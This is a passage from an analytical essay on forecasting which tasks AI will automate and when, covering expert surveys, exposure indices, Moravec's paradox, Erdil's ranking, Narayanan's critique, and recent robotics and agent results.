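Delay makes research judgment harder to grade. By the time a research direction has proved valuable, the result also reflects the skill, funding and luck of the people who pursued it, and no grader can fully separate these influences. Models can improve fast when results come quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty.

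A task can avoid these problems without an automatic check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a study in which US adults correctly identified 71% of AI images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025, which is close to chance. Quick human feedback may have helped, since viewers can judge in a second or two whether a picture looks real. But it may not explain much of the improvement, because image models also learn by imitating a huge supply of real pictures.

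### Lagging behind, or stuck

On a more optimistic reading, judgment is just behind by a fixed time. Models were weak at mathematics not long before they settled famous open problems, and research taste could be next. This reading makes a testable prediction. If horizons in two kinds of work both double every D months and one is L months behind, the ratio between them stays at:

2^(L / D)

The ratio of 17 at OpenAI is about 4.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents' time horizon on employees' tasks would be about 15 months behind that on METR's tasks. That fits METR's earlier measurements, which put the best models' time horizon at two to four hours in mid-2025. If the lag stayed the same, agents' time horizon on OpenAI's tasks would reach one working week in early 2028.

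Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly, which suggests that the lag has been getting longer, unless employees were giving the agents harder work. Help Net Security reports that success rates in OpenAI's data generally rose within several difficulty categories, so the agents were at least improving.

Epoch AI's scores don't fit well with the idea that judgment follows general ability after a fixed delay. Between the October and November rounds, Anthropic's Fable models went from 65% to 82%, while OpenAI's Astra models stayed at 65%. With a fixed delay, two models with nearly equal benchmark scores should have done about equally well. Something specific to how Anthropic trained or ran Fable 5.2 seems to have helped. The difference could be partly chance because there were so few tasks, and any changes that Epoch AI made between rounds would make the scores less comparable. Still,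 a rise of 17 points in under a month suggests that training can improve judgment.

METR's evaluation designs offer no such sign of progress. When no model produces a useful design, the number of useful designs cannot show whether the latest model is closer than the last, so METR would need a finer scale. For now, the lag interpretation is reasonably convincing for charts, data analysis and other work where an experienced colleague can quickly see what is wrong. It is much weaker for choosing what to study, because neither training nor testing the agents produces many clear examples of success.

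### Spending more on judgment

Individual attempts at hard questions use little compute. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran it on nine sets of benchmark problems. At Anthropic's rates of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, $26.54 buys at most 3.3 million tokens read or 660,000 written. At the 1e11 FLOP per token assumed earlier, the total is between 7e16 and 3e17 FLOP, or one to six minutes of a human brain's computation. These problems are mostly easier to grade than Epoch AI's, so they give only a rough idea of how much compute a research task would need.

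A researcher with many agents uses much more. Udinmwen reports that some spend up to $23,000 a day on them. At the public rates for GPT-6 Astra, that would buy 460 million output tokens or 2.3 billion input tokens, which would take 5e19 to 2e20 FLOP to process. A brain would need 13 to 64 hours to do the same amount of computation. The heaviest users' agents may therefore do more computation in a day than the users' own brains.

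Some evidence suggests that longer thinking helps. Fable 5.2 wrote almost four times as many tokens as the median competing model in the Artificial Analysis tests, and it did best on Epoch AI's tasks. But better training could explain both results, and nobody has published a comparison of the same model on Epoch AI's tasks with different amounts of compute.

Making many attempts helps less than it does in mathematics, because there is no checker like Lean to identify the good ones. If a model had a 10% chance of designing a useful evaluation, ten independent attempts would include at least one useful design 65% of the time. But if the model chose among them at random, it would deliver a useful one only 10% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. A researcher could read them all, but at an hour each that would take ten hours per useful design on average, and many researchers would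 rather write the evaluation themselves.

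## Surveys and exposure studies that ranked tasks in advance

Ho's forecasts covered three of his own tasks. Since 2013, other researchers have made similar forecasts on a much larger scale, and many are now old enough to check. In surveys, AI researchers gave a date for each task. Economists scored tasks or occupations by how well they suited the technology of the day.

### What the surveys asked

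*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would be able to do 32 tasks. It received 352 responses, a 21% response rate. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and received 738 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which added seven tasks and four publication venues, paid respondents $50 each and received 2,778 responses. Each respondent gave dates for only four tasks, so some tasks had as few as 24 estimates in 2016. In 2023 each task had about 250.

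A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. This standard is easier to meet than automation, because nobody has to build the system or run it for less than a person's wage. But some tasks have demanding conditions. The Go program may train on only as many games as a top human player has played. The StarCraft program has to beat the best players using a video of the screen, so AlphaStar, which outranked 99.8% of players, does not qualify. The mathematics task requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems itself.

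The answers depended heavily on how Grace's team phrased the question. Half of the respondents gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chances that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2016 the first group gave AI a 50% chance of writing a top-40 pop song within 10 years, while the second group gave it a 27.5% chance. To combine the two groups, the team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The combined date for the Go task was 2034, about nine years later than the date from the first group alone.

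The gap was even larger for the 2023 survey's questions about all human work. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do so for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the two questions and found that the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

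### The forecasts and what happened

The table's dates for 2016 and 2022 are medians from the people who were asked for a year, as listed in Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2023 dates combine both versions of the question, which tends to make them later.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 | Done in 2019 |
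| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | By 2033 | Not done when last scored, in 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 | Done by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2024–25 | 2032 | By 2033 | Not shown; AlphaZero played 21 million games |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | By 2033 | Done in 2021 |
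| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | Done, judging by the harder problems AI has solved |
| Choose and prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Proofs done in 2026; choosing theorems untested |
| Build a website that takes payments | – | – | By 2028 | Done, judging by larger software projects |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a conference paper | – | – | 2042 | Parts of the work, but not reliably the whole |
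| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | – | – | 2050 | Done in May 2026 |

The clearest error is in the last row, where the question describes an AI that receives a list of famous unsolved problems and solves one without further human input. OpenAI's model settled the unit distance problem in a similar way, 24 years before the date the researchers gave. They also expected a robot to wire a new house by 2040, ten years before they expected AI to solve such a problem, but electricians still do that work.

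Other rows are harder to score. Levermore (2023) judged in February that AI could not yet write the history essay, while Alexander counted it as done that year. Robots have folded clothes in demonstrations, but this does not show that they can fold as fast as a shop worker.

Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have raised the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29. Randomly shuffling the dates among the tasks raised it to 0.31. These results suggest that the researchers knew something about the order as well as the general pace, though Levermore shuffled only once and used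 rounded probabilities.

Much of that good score came from tasks that the researchers had put decades away and that AI had not done by 2023, including the Putnam and the theorems. Levermore's method gave each of these two a 10% chance, so each added 0.1², or 0.01, to a total that he then divided by 32. If they were marked as done, each would add 0.9², or 0.81. With nothing else changed, the average would rise by 0.05 to 0.26, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

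The 2022 forecasts went wrong much sooner. Alexander counted nine tasks that AI had done earlier than the 2022 median forecast, and none that it had done later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. AI had already done some of these tasks before the survey. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and could do five more, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. How soon the researchers expected AI to do a task had a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with whether AI had done it. Both the 2016 and 2022 panels expected the video game Angry Birds to be among the first tasks at which AI would beat people, but people were still better at it in 2023.

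Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem, and would have chosen the same number in any year. If so, the predicted dates should have slipped by six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, whereas forecasts of a fixed date should not have slipped at all. The median slip was three years. The mathematics tasks were an exception, with the predicted date for the Putnam moving 24 years earlier, to 2027, which turned out to be close.

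The researchers also tended to rank their own work last. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they gave even odds of automating truck drivers within 10 years, retail salespeople within 13.5, surgeons within 30 and AI researchers within 50. In 2023 Grace's team asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical jobs received the most answers, 91, followed by the sciences with 77.

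### Scoring jobs by what computers could do

Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford published the best-known economic ranking in 2013. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 US occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one needs. They concluded that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

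In a passage Erdil quotes, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could write rules for every situation, which requires that "the criteria for success are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". They were wrong about the need for rules, since language models learned to write a good history essay from examples. Measurable criteria were a good guide to games, proofs and code, which are the easiest and most reliable tasks to score, but they mattered because they make reinforcement learning easier, not because they help a programmer write rules.

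Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher then at the Chinese company Baidu, gave a simpler rule in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. He wrote that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. Speech transcription clearly fits the rule, since Alexander dates human-level transcription to 2022. The rule failed for clicking the right button on a screen, which takes a person about a second, because early OSWorld agents still often missed in 2024.

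Ng's rule doesn't cover tasks that take longer than a second, so AI's ability to write proofs and software doesn't contradict it, but does show that one second was not the limit of what AI could do. Ng also published a table of what AI could do at the time, and Erdil points out that it did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. A reader who expected only improvements in the listed abilities would have missed the main advances of the next decade.

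### Exposure to language models

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou and colleagues rated how exposed the tasks in US occupations are to language models. A task counts as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes a person without lowering the quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 both applied the scoring rules. According to Erdil, the ratings imply that about 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed.

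Occupations that rely on programming and writing were rated as highly exposed, and that prediction has held up well. Those that rely on scientific skill and critical thinking were given low exposure. The prediction for scientific skill has been less accurate, since OpenAI's agents now do some of the company's research. The one for critical thinking has been more accurate, given how models did on the judgment tasks. Erdil disputes the ranking of science, arguing that people have no specially efficient way of doing it, whereas they do for seeing and moving.

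An exposure score describes what a technology can speed up when the raters assess it. Calling it a forecast is therefore a little unfair to Eloundou and colleagues, but economists have used it as one. Erdil describes how Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US output by about 0.7% over ten years:

- about 20% of tasks are exposed, and 23% of those are worth automating, so AI takes over 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks
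- AI saves 30% of the labour cost of these tasks, and labour is about half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by 15%
- a 15% lower cost means 1 / 0.85 = 1.176 times as much output for the same money, and 4.6% × 17.6% ≈ 0.8%

The result is slightly above Acemoglu's because the inputs here are rounded. The first two percentages describe AI as it was in 2023 or 2024, and the second is the Svanberg estimate for computer vision, not language. If AI later learns to do half of all tasks and the other figures stay the same, the result rises to 2%. Erdil therefore accepts the estimate for slightly better language models but not for AI in ten years.

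### What people hand to AI at work

Records of actual use offer another way to check the rankings. The first Anthropic Economic Index (February 2025) matched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to the US government's list of occupational tasks. About 37% of the conversations involved computer and mathematical work, a field that employs about 3% of US workers. Arts and media came next, with about 10%. These results fit well with Eloundou's high scores for programming and writing.

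AI researchers most often named computer work as among the last kinds of job to be automated, but it leads the index of tasks people bring to Claude by a wide margin. Both findings can be right, because programmers can hand over many of their tasks long before a machine can do the whole job. Still, such a large lead would be odd if computer work really were the most resistant to AI.

Use is still a poor measure of automation. A usage index counts conversations, and a failed task can produce more of them than a successful one. Ho's long exchange with Claude over an article he then rejected would look like a lot of writing by AI. Anthropic partly accounts for this by separating conversations in which people hand over the whole task, about 43% in the first index, from those in which they work on it with the model, but people who hand over a task may still throw the result away.

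A chatbot's records can also miss complete automation, such as Waymo's driverless trips or software that sorts a company's invoices without anyone typing a request. The users of one chatbot are also not typical workers. Programmers adopted these tools early, work in text and can test the result immediately, so their share of conversations would be high even if AI were equally good at many other jobs.

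As with planning at OpenAI, people may also choose not to give a model some tasks for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as privacy or company rules. Usage data are most informative when they track the same people over time. If the same programmers start handing over longer tasks and correcting the results less often, the model has probably improved.

### The order of tasks and the dates

The seven tasks in the table with a 2016 date form 21 pairs, and in each pair the researchers expected AI to do one task first. If the theorems count as done and laundry and the Go task as not done, the actual order is known for every pair except laundry and Go. The researchers were right about 12 of those 20 pairs, while a coin toss would average 10. In seven of the eight mistakes, they expected AI to do laundry or Go before a task it has already done, such as the Putnam. The sample is small and includes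 some of the most surprising results, so the pattern of the mistakes matters more than the exact count.

The theorems came 40 years early and laundry was late, so a general misjudgment of the speed of progress cannot explain these errors. Dividing the researchers' 50-year wait for the theorems by five would move that forecast from 2066 to 2026, but the same correction would have put laundry-folding robots in shops in 2017. By 2023, Levermore could already see that text and programming were ahead of the forecasts and that games and robotics were behind them.

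The researchers ordered tasks much better within a single field. They expected AI to write simple Python before building a payment website, and to solve contest mathematics problems before proving publishable theorems. They did badly when comparing unlike things, such as proving a theorem with folding shirts, or how well a program eventually plays with how many games it needs to learn.

Dates are easier to forecast when there is a trend to extend and the period is short. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, though they underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. Forecasts a few years ahead have been too cautious even on a single benchmark. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that AI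 would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one recent batch of these problems.

The researchers' predicted dates for mathematics were wrong by decades, though later panels moved some of them in the right direction. In both 2016 and 2022, researchers predicted that AI would be able to fold laundry in about five years.

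## Moravec's paradox and Erdil's ranking of tasks

Researchers use the term "Moravec's paradox" for the pattern that tasks people find hard, such as logic, are easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as seeing, are hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), where he wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Decades later, AI could prove new theorems, which very few people can do, before it could fold a shirt, which almost anyone can do.

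Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement have evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, reasoning seems difficult only because humans have not had time to evolve to be good at it.

A skill's evolutionary age does not fully explain how hard it is to automate. Basic communication is also old, yet computers pass information to each other far faster than people do. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, extended the argument and used it to predict which work AI would take over first.

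### What evolution could have designed

Erdil starts with how much information the genome can hold. Suppose it takes one byte to record the strength of each connection in the brain:

- Brain: 1e14 connections × 1 byte = 100 terabytes
- Genome: 3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 750 megabytes

Erdil puts the genome at 400 megabytes, but on either figure the brain holds more than 100,000 times as much information. People also share a good part of their genome with plants, which have no nervous system. The genome therefore can't specify the strength of every connection in the brain. It can specify the brain's layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and the rest has to come from experience. In AI terms, evolution corresponds to researchers designing a network and its training method, and childhood corresponds to the training run.

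By this argument, genes can't contain a complete list of connections, but a short set of rules can still produce a complicated skill. A foal walks within hours of birth, so its genes must supply much of what it needs to walk. If humans also inherit part of their ability to move, Moravec's case is stronger for physical skills, because a robot has to learn what an animal partly inherits.

Erdil then argues that AI is still worse than people at some tasks because the brain has better algorithms for them. Compute and data can't explain the gap, because the largest models already match the brain in training compute and learn from far more data. The brain's algorithms aren't better for every task. Many language models, for example, can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them.

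Evolution should have produced the best algorithms for skills that are old and that strongly affected how many offspring an animal left. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when its companions are bad at it. General reasoning is too recent, since even a vital trait can take many generations to spread. Antibiotic resistance, for example, can take hundreds of generations to become common among bacteria exposed to antibiotics in a laboratory. Erdil admits that this step of the argument assumes evolution still had room to improve. If it had quickly found the best possible design for an eye or a hand, extra time would have made no difference.

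The resulting rule is that AI should take over a task early if evolution has done little to optimise people for it and AI can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

### The gap between the best and the rest

Nobody can directly measure how strongly evolution worked on a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at the gap between the median person and the best after the same amount of training. Natural selection tends to bring everyone to a similar level at whatever matters most for survival. One mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, for example, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's. A wide gap therefore suggests that AI will take over the task early. This proxy also explains why the paradox is surprising. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers stand out, so they underestimate the difficulty of tasks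 like picking up a cup, which almost everyone does about equally well.

Erdil gives figures for chess in an Epoch AI podcast. A club player has a rating of about 1200 and a world champion about 2800. By the Elo formula, that gap gives the champion odds of 10,000 to one. Chess programs needed about 100,000 times as much compute, counting the gains from better software, to get from club level to champion level. The gap between people is much smaller in the marathon, where the record is about two hours and an ordinary adult could walk the distance in about nine.

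The condition of equal training is hard to meet. A chess champion has usually practised since childhood, so part of the gap comes from practice and is not evidence about evolution.

Researchers have directly measured the gap between people in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had persuaders chat by text about policy questions with members of the British public, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

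| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 14 |

Individuals within each group differed very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. By Erdil's proxy, such a narrow spread suggests that AI should master persuasion late, but AI outperformed every group. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI also raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

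Much of the AI's lead came from speed. The debaters typed 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 in less than a second. Typed chats between strangers also leave out faces, voices and years of acquaintance, which may be the parts of persuasion that evolution shaped most. The effects were mostly short-lived. Five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up, and the shift produced by the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

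Even so, AI matched coached debaters when it had to write at their pace, so Erdil's proxy was wrong for text. His criteria fit this result better. He counts communication as a skill that evolution did little to optimise, and there is plenty of text to learn from, so by his criteria AI should have mastered it early.

### The ranking, two years on

In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would take over abstract reasoning in mathematics and research, software engineering, and art that needs no physical skill, and would do substantial parts of senior management. He expected jobs that demand dexterity, such as car repair, plumbing and surgery, to be automated later. Teachers and pharmacists fall outside this later group because their jobs, though usually done in person, require no complex perception or movement.

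| Work | Erdil's prediction | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and research reasoning | Early | AI has settled famous open problems but is weak at designing research |
| Software engineering | Early | Agents complete about half of test tasks that take a person a working week, but do worse on employees' real requests |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | People can barely tell recent AI images from real ones, but AI still fails most freelance projects |
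| Senior management | Early, in part | Agents run simulated shops at a profit but do poorly at long-term planning |
| Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Late | Robots still fail at most work that involves fitting parts together |

The prediction for mathematics is the clearest success, but it wasn't bold by then. AI was already close to perfect on some school contests, so anyone extending the trend would have predicted the same. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil argued that people could have expected this even earlier, because many of AI's first successes, such as chess, required complex reasoning. The theory was less useful for predicting timing. Erdil said on the Epoch AI podcast that in 2023 he had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad.

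Erdil's prediction about management is harder to check. He expected AI to make managers much more productive, but he thought people would keep the jobs for social and legal reasons, and he warned that training data would be especially scarce. An AI running a vending machine is a poor test, since he was thinking of people who lead large companies. The evidence on art is also limited, because a convincing picture is only part of what an illustrator sells.

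### Robots that stop to think

The tasks near the end of the ranking depend on dexterity, and dexterity results from autumn 2026 range from near perfect to zero. Most robot research uses specialist models, which learn from recordings of robots at work and turn camera images directly into movements. *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tasks, reports that these models often had near-zero success at driving a screw or plugging in a charger, the kind of work mechanics do every day. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no specialist model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task. All of them failed at object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, because they cannot use what their cameras showed earlier.

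General AI models do much better at controlling a robot arm. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to a real arm at Apple. The model looked at the camera images, wrote code to move the gripper, checked the result and decided what to do next. It was given no demonstrations and no ready-made routine for grasping. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, while two leading specialist models succeeded in 49 and 30. One task was to cover several cubes with cups and then uncover the yellow one. Opus 5.5 succeeded in all nine attempts, and neither specialist succeeded in any.

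The general model works around its lack of motor skill by reasoning. When a book lay too flat to grasp, the agent pushed it to the edge of the table and gripped the part that stuck out. Newer models are better at this. On 120 simulated tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 35% of the time, while Opus 5.5, which is less than a year newer, succeeded 83% of the time.

Successful trials on the real arm were slow, averaging 280 seconds, of which the model spent 211 reasoning. Pushing four cubes into a straight line with a spatula took ten minutes. The amount of computation is probably small. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, 211 seconds of reasoning comes to about 10,000 tokens, or 1e15 FLOP at the rate assumed for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A human brain does that much computation in one second. Even if reading the images took fifty times as much, the total would be less than a minute of the brain's computation.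 The delay comes from producing the tokens one after another, so faster chips and smaller models could shorten it.

Whole-body work is less advanced. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was perfect at playing a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them managed to leave any laundry in the washing machine. These results fit the paradox well, except that every model could walk the robot across a room, and mobility was one of Moravec's two examples of what machines could not do.

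Robots also improve quickly when they have better data. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports the company Figure's own results for its humanoid robots. They completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, while a version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%.

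Erdil's prediction about mechanics, plumbers and surgeons has therefore held so far, but the jobs he expects to be automated late may not all be automated at the same time. A robot that thinks for four minutes between movements could still be useful for plumbing repairs, but not for surgery, where a bleeding artery has to be closed quickly.

### Narayanan's critique

In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejected the paradox altogether in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. He argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. He says researchers seldom discuss either kind, because the easy tasks are dull and the hard ones seem hopeless.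 They concentrate on tasks where people and machines differ, such as football and web search, so the differences they find reflect how they chose the tasks.

This effect can be strong. Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so the two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated. If researchers ignore 20 of the tasks that are easy for both and 20 that are hard for both, the correlation among the remaining 60 is −0.67. An earlier essay, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, similarly argues that a task's difficulty for people and its difficulty for computers are weakly related rather than opposed.

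Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, covers a much broader sample. Schaal had three AI models score about 19,000 tasks from the US government's list of occupations on four criteria drawn from Erdil's article:

- how much people's performance varies
- how much training data exists
- how much the task depends on know-how that is hard to put into words
- how far the brain's algorithms are ahead of AI's

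Management, technical and scientific jobs are the most exposed in the index, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs are the least. This matches Erdil's ranking but only weakly supports it, because the criteria came from Erdil and the scores are AI models' ratings of tasks, not records of what AI has done. Online merchants are among the most exposed occupations, but the shop that Claude ran in Anthropic's office lost money over time.

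METR's data provide a better test, at least within software. Over most of the range of task lengths, tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, the opposite of what the paradox would suggest. The survey forecasts were also more accurate within a field than between fields. The paradox is therefore most useful for comparing very different kinds of work, such as proofs and plumbing, but not for ranking two programming tasks. Erdil would probably accept this, since he thinks that brains and artificial networks work in similar ways. In his view, evolution selected for some abilities more strongly than others, and this hides the correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI.

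A task can quickly leave Narayanan's category of tasks that are hard for both humans and AI. In January 2026, the unit distance problem and the Riemann hypothesis would have belonged there. By the end of November, an OpenAI model had settled the unit distance problem, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Narayanan also objects that the paradox reflects what AI researchers choose to work on. This is partly true, since prestige once drew computing power to chess and money now draws effort to programming. But a lack of interest can't explain why driving took so long, because Waymo, as Narayanan himself notes, began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

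### Image recognition, and the case for data

Computer vision is Narayanan's strongest counterexample. Researchers cited it as proof of the paradox until deep learning suddenly improved object recognition around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book, but researchers lacked the computing power that graphics chips later provided.

The figures support him. Training AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, took about 5e17 FLOP. A computer typical of 1980s AI research, running a million instructions a second, would have needed about 16,000 years to do the same training. According to a remark on Willison's blog, by 2025 nobody had identified a task at which human radiologists beat AI, although the number of radiologists was still growing.

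Vision came late to computers, as Moravec would have predicted. They could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but Erdil dates human-level outlining of objects in photographs to the 2010s. A forecaster in 2010 who judged tasks only by how long ago the skill evolved would have missed this breakthrough, because old skills can still be automated.

A reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site quotes a rival explanation, that the order in which AI automates tasks depends entirely on how much relevant training data exists. The two explanations are hard to separate because they usually predict the same order. For example, people see and move without thinking about how they do it, so they have written very little about it. Cases in which an evolutionarily old skill has plenty of data, or a new skill has little, would help distinguish the explanations.

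| | Plenty of data or practice | Little data or practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Old skill** | Recognising objects: human level in the 2010s | Handling objects: improving but unreliable |
| **New skill** | Go, proofs and code: at or above human level on many tasks | Choosing research questions, running a company: below human level |

In these cases, data predicts the outcome better than age does. Driving fits less well, because Tesla has a huge supply of recordings and still needs human supervisors. But driving also demands far more reliability than the other tasks. Narayanan's own objection applies to the table too, since these are cases that researchers found interesting.

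Evolution may still explain how much data AI needs. A small child can recognise cats after seeing a few, while early image classifiers needed many labelled examples. If the brain has a better algorithm for an evolutionarily old skill, AI can compensate with more data, which is consistent with Erdil's rule. AI would then be slow to master such skills only where the data is expensive to collect, as it is for robots.

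### Whether reasoning is a separate skill

Narayanan's deepest disagreement with Moravec is about reasoning. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks by following logical rules. These programs worked in small worlds with complete rules and failed outside them. Reasoning about the real world requires common sense, which believers in the paradox count as hard for AI. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning depends on all the skills that animal brains learned earlier, and that it may not exist as a separate skill that a machine could learn without the others.

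Part of this is now out of date. He wrote that AI reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". Four months later, a general-purpose model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, without the list of permitted moves that a chess program has. Language models also learned to reason without a body or an evolutionary history. Because they learned from text by people who had both, his suspicion could still be right about where reasoning originally came from, but it was a poor predictor of what AI could learn.

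He also doubted that there is one general skill called reasoning. The Apple experiment is evidence that reasoning has at least a large shared component, because models not trained on that robot arm controlled it better than the specialists. But two models with nearly equal benchmark scores differed by 17 points on Epoch AI's office tasks, so a single general ability does not fully explain performance.

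His alternative explanation has held up much better. He suggested that AI reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, because no program can immediately identify which of a million legal arguments are good. AI has since made its most dramatic advances where a program can check the answer, and it still falls short on research plans and evaluation designs. Medicine may have another limit, because a model can't deduce undiscovered facts about the body, however well it reasons.

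Narayanan warned that the paradox gives false comfort about robots, since a breakthrough could come at any time. The Apple results, which came ten months later, seem to support his warning. He also argued that forecasts of new abilities matter less than people think, because society adopts technology slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam with electricity. This argument works well for cars and plumbing robots, but less well for a proof, which other mathematicians can use as soon as someone posts it.

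### Where sustained agency fits

Sustained agency is hard to place in Erdil's scheme. Animals have looked for food, avoided danger and raised young for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did these things badly left fewer offspring. By that standard, agency is an old and highly optimised skill. But keeping a budget, contracts and a delivery schedule consistent for a year depends on writing and arithmetic, which are only a few thousand years old.

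Erdil treats agency as an evolutionarily old ability. In the podcast he argued that nearly everyone can carry out a simple plan and adapt it when something changes, and that such a narrow spread suggests strong optimisation. He guessed that agency would probably not be the next major ability AI acquired. Yet his 2024 article put parts of senior management among the tasks AI would automate early, because people vary so much in how well they lead companies. Much of that work also requires agency, since managers pursue goals over months. His proxy, the variation between people, therefore gives conflicting predictions about agency depending on whether he looks at ordinary people or executives.

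He supported his view with a puzzle that takes very little time or memory to solve. A folder contains 16 numbered files, one of which holds a password. The model is told that if any file is empty, all files with lower numbers are empty too, and it pays a dollar for each command. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. The models of the time opened files at random until they found it. In another version, a password worth $3 was in one of ten files, and each look cost $1. A random search takes 5.5 looks on average, so it is best not to play, but the models usually played.

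These mistakes resemble the first vending-machine failures, in which an agent closed its business over a delivery that was due later the same day. An animal that finds no food at a familiar place will often come back and look again, so the skill the agent lacked is an old one. In the newer failures, agents lose a fact when they shorten their notes, or miss an email that changes an expense claim. Those tasks rely on writing, which is a recent part of agency. Agents therefore seem to have improved first at the older part, which would be odd if a skill's evolutionary age were the main obstacle to automating it. The cases are too few to settle the matter, and developers may simply have trained against the most embarrassing mistakes.

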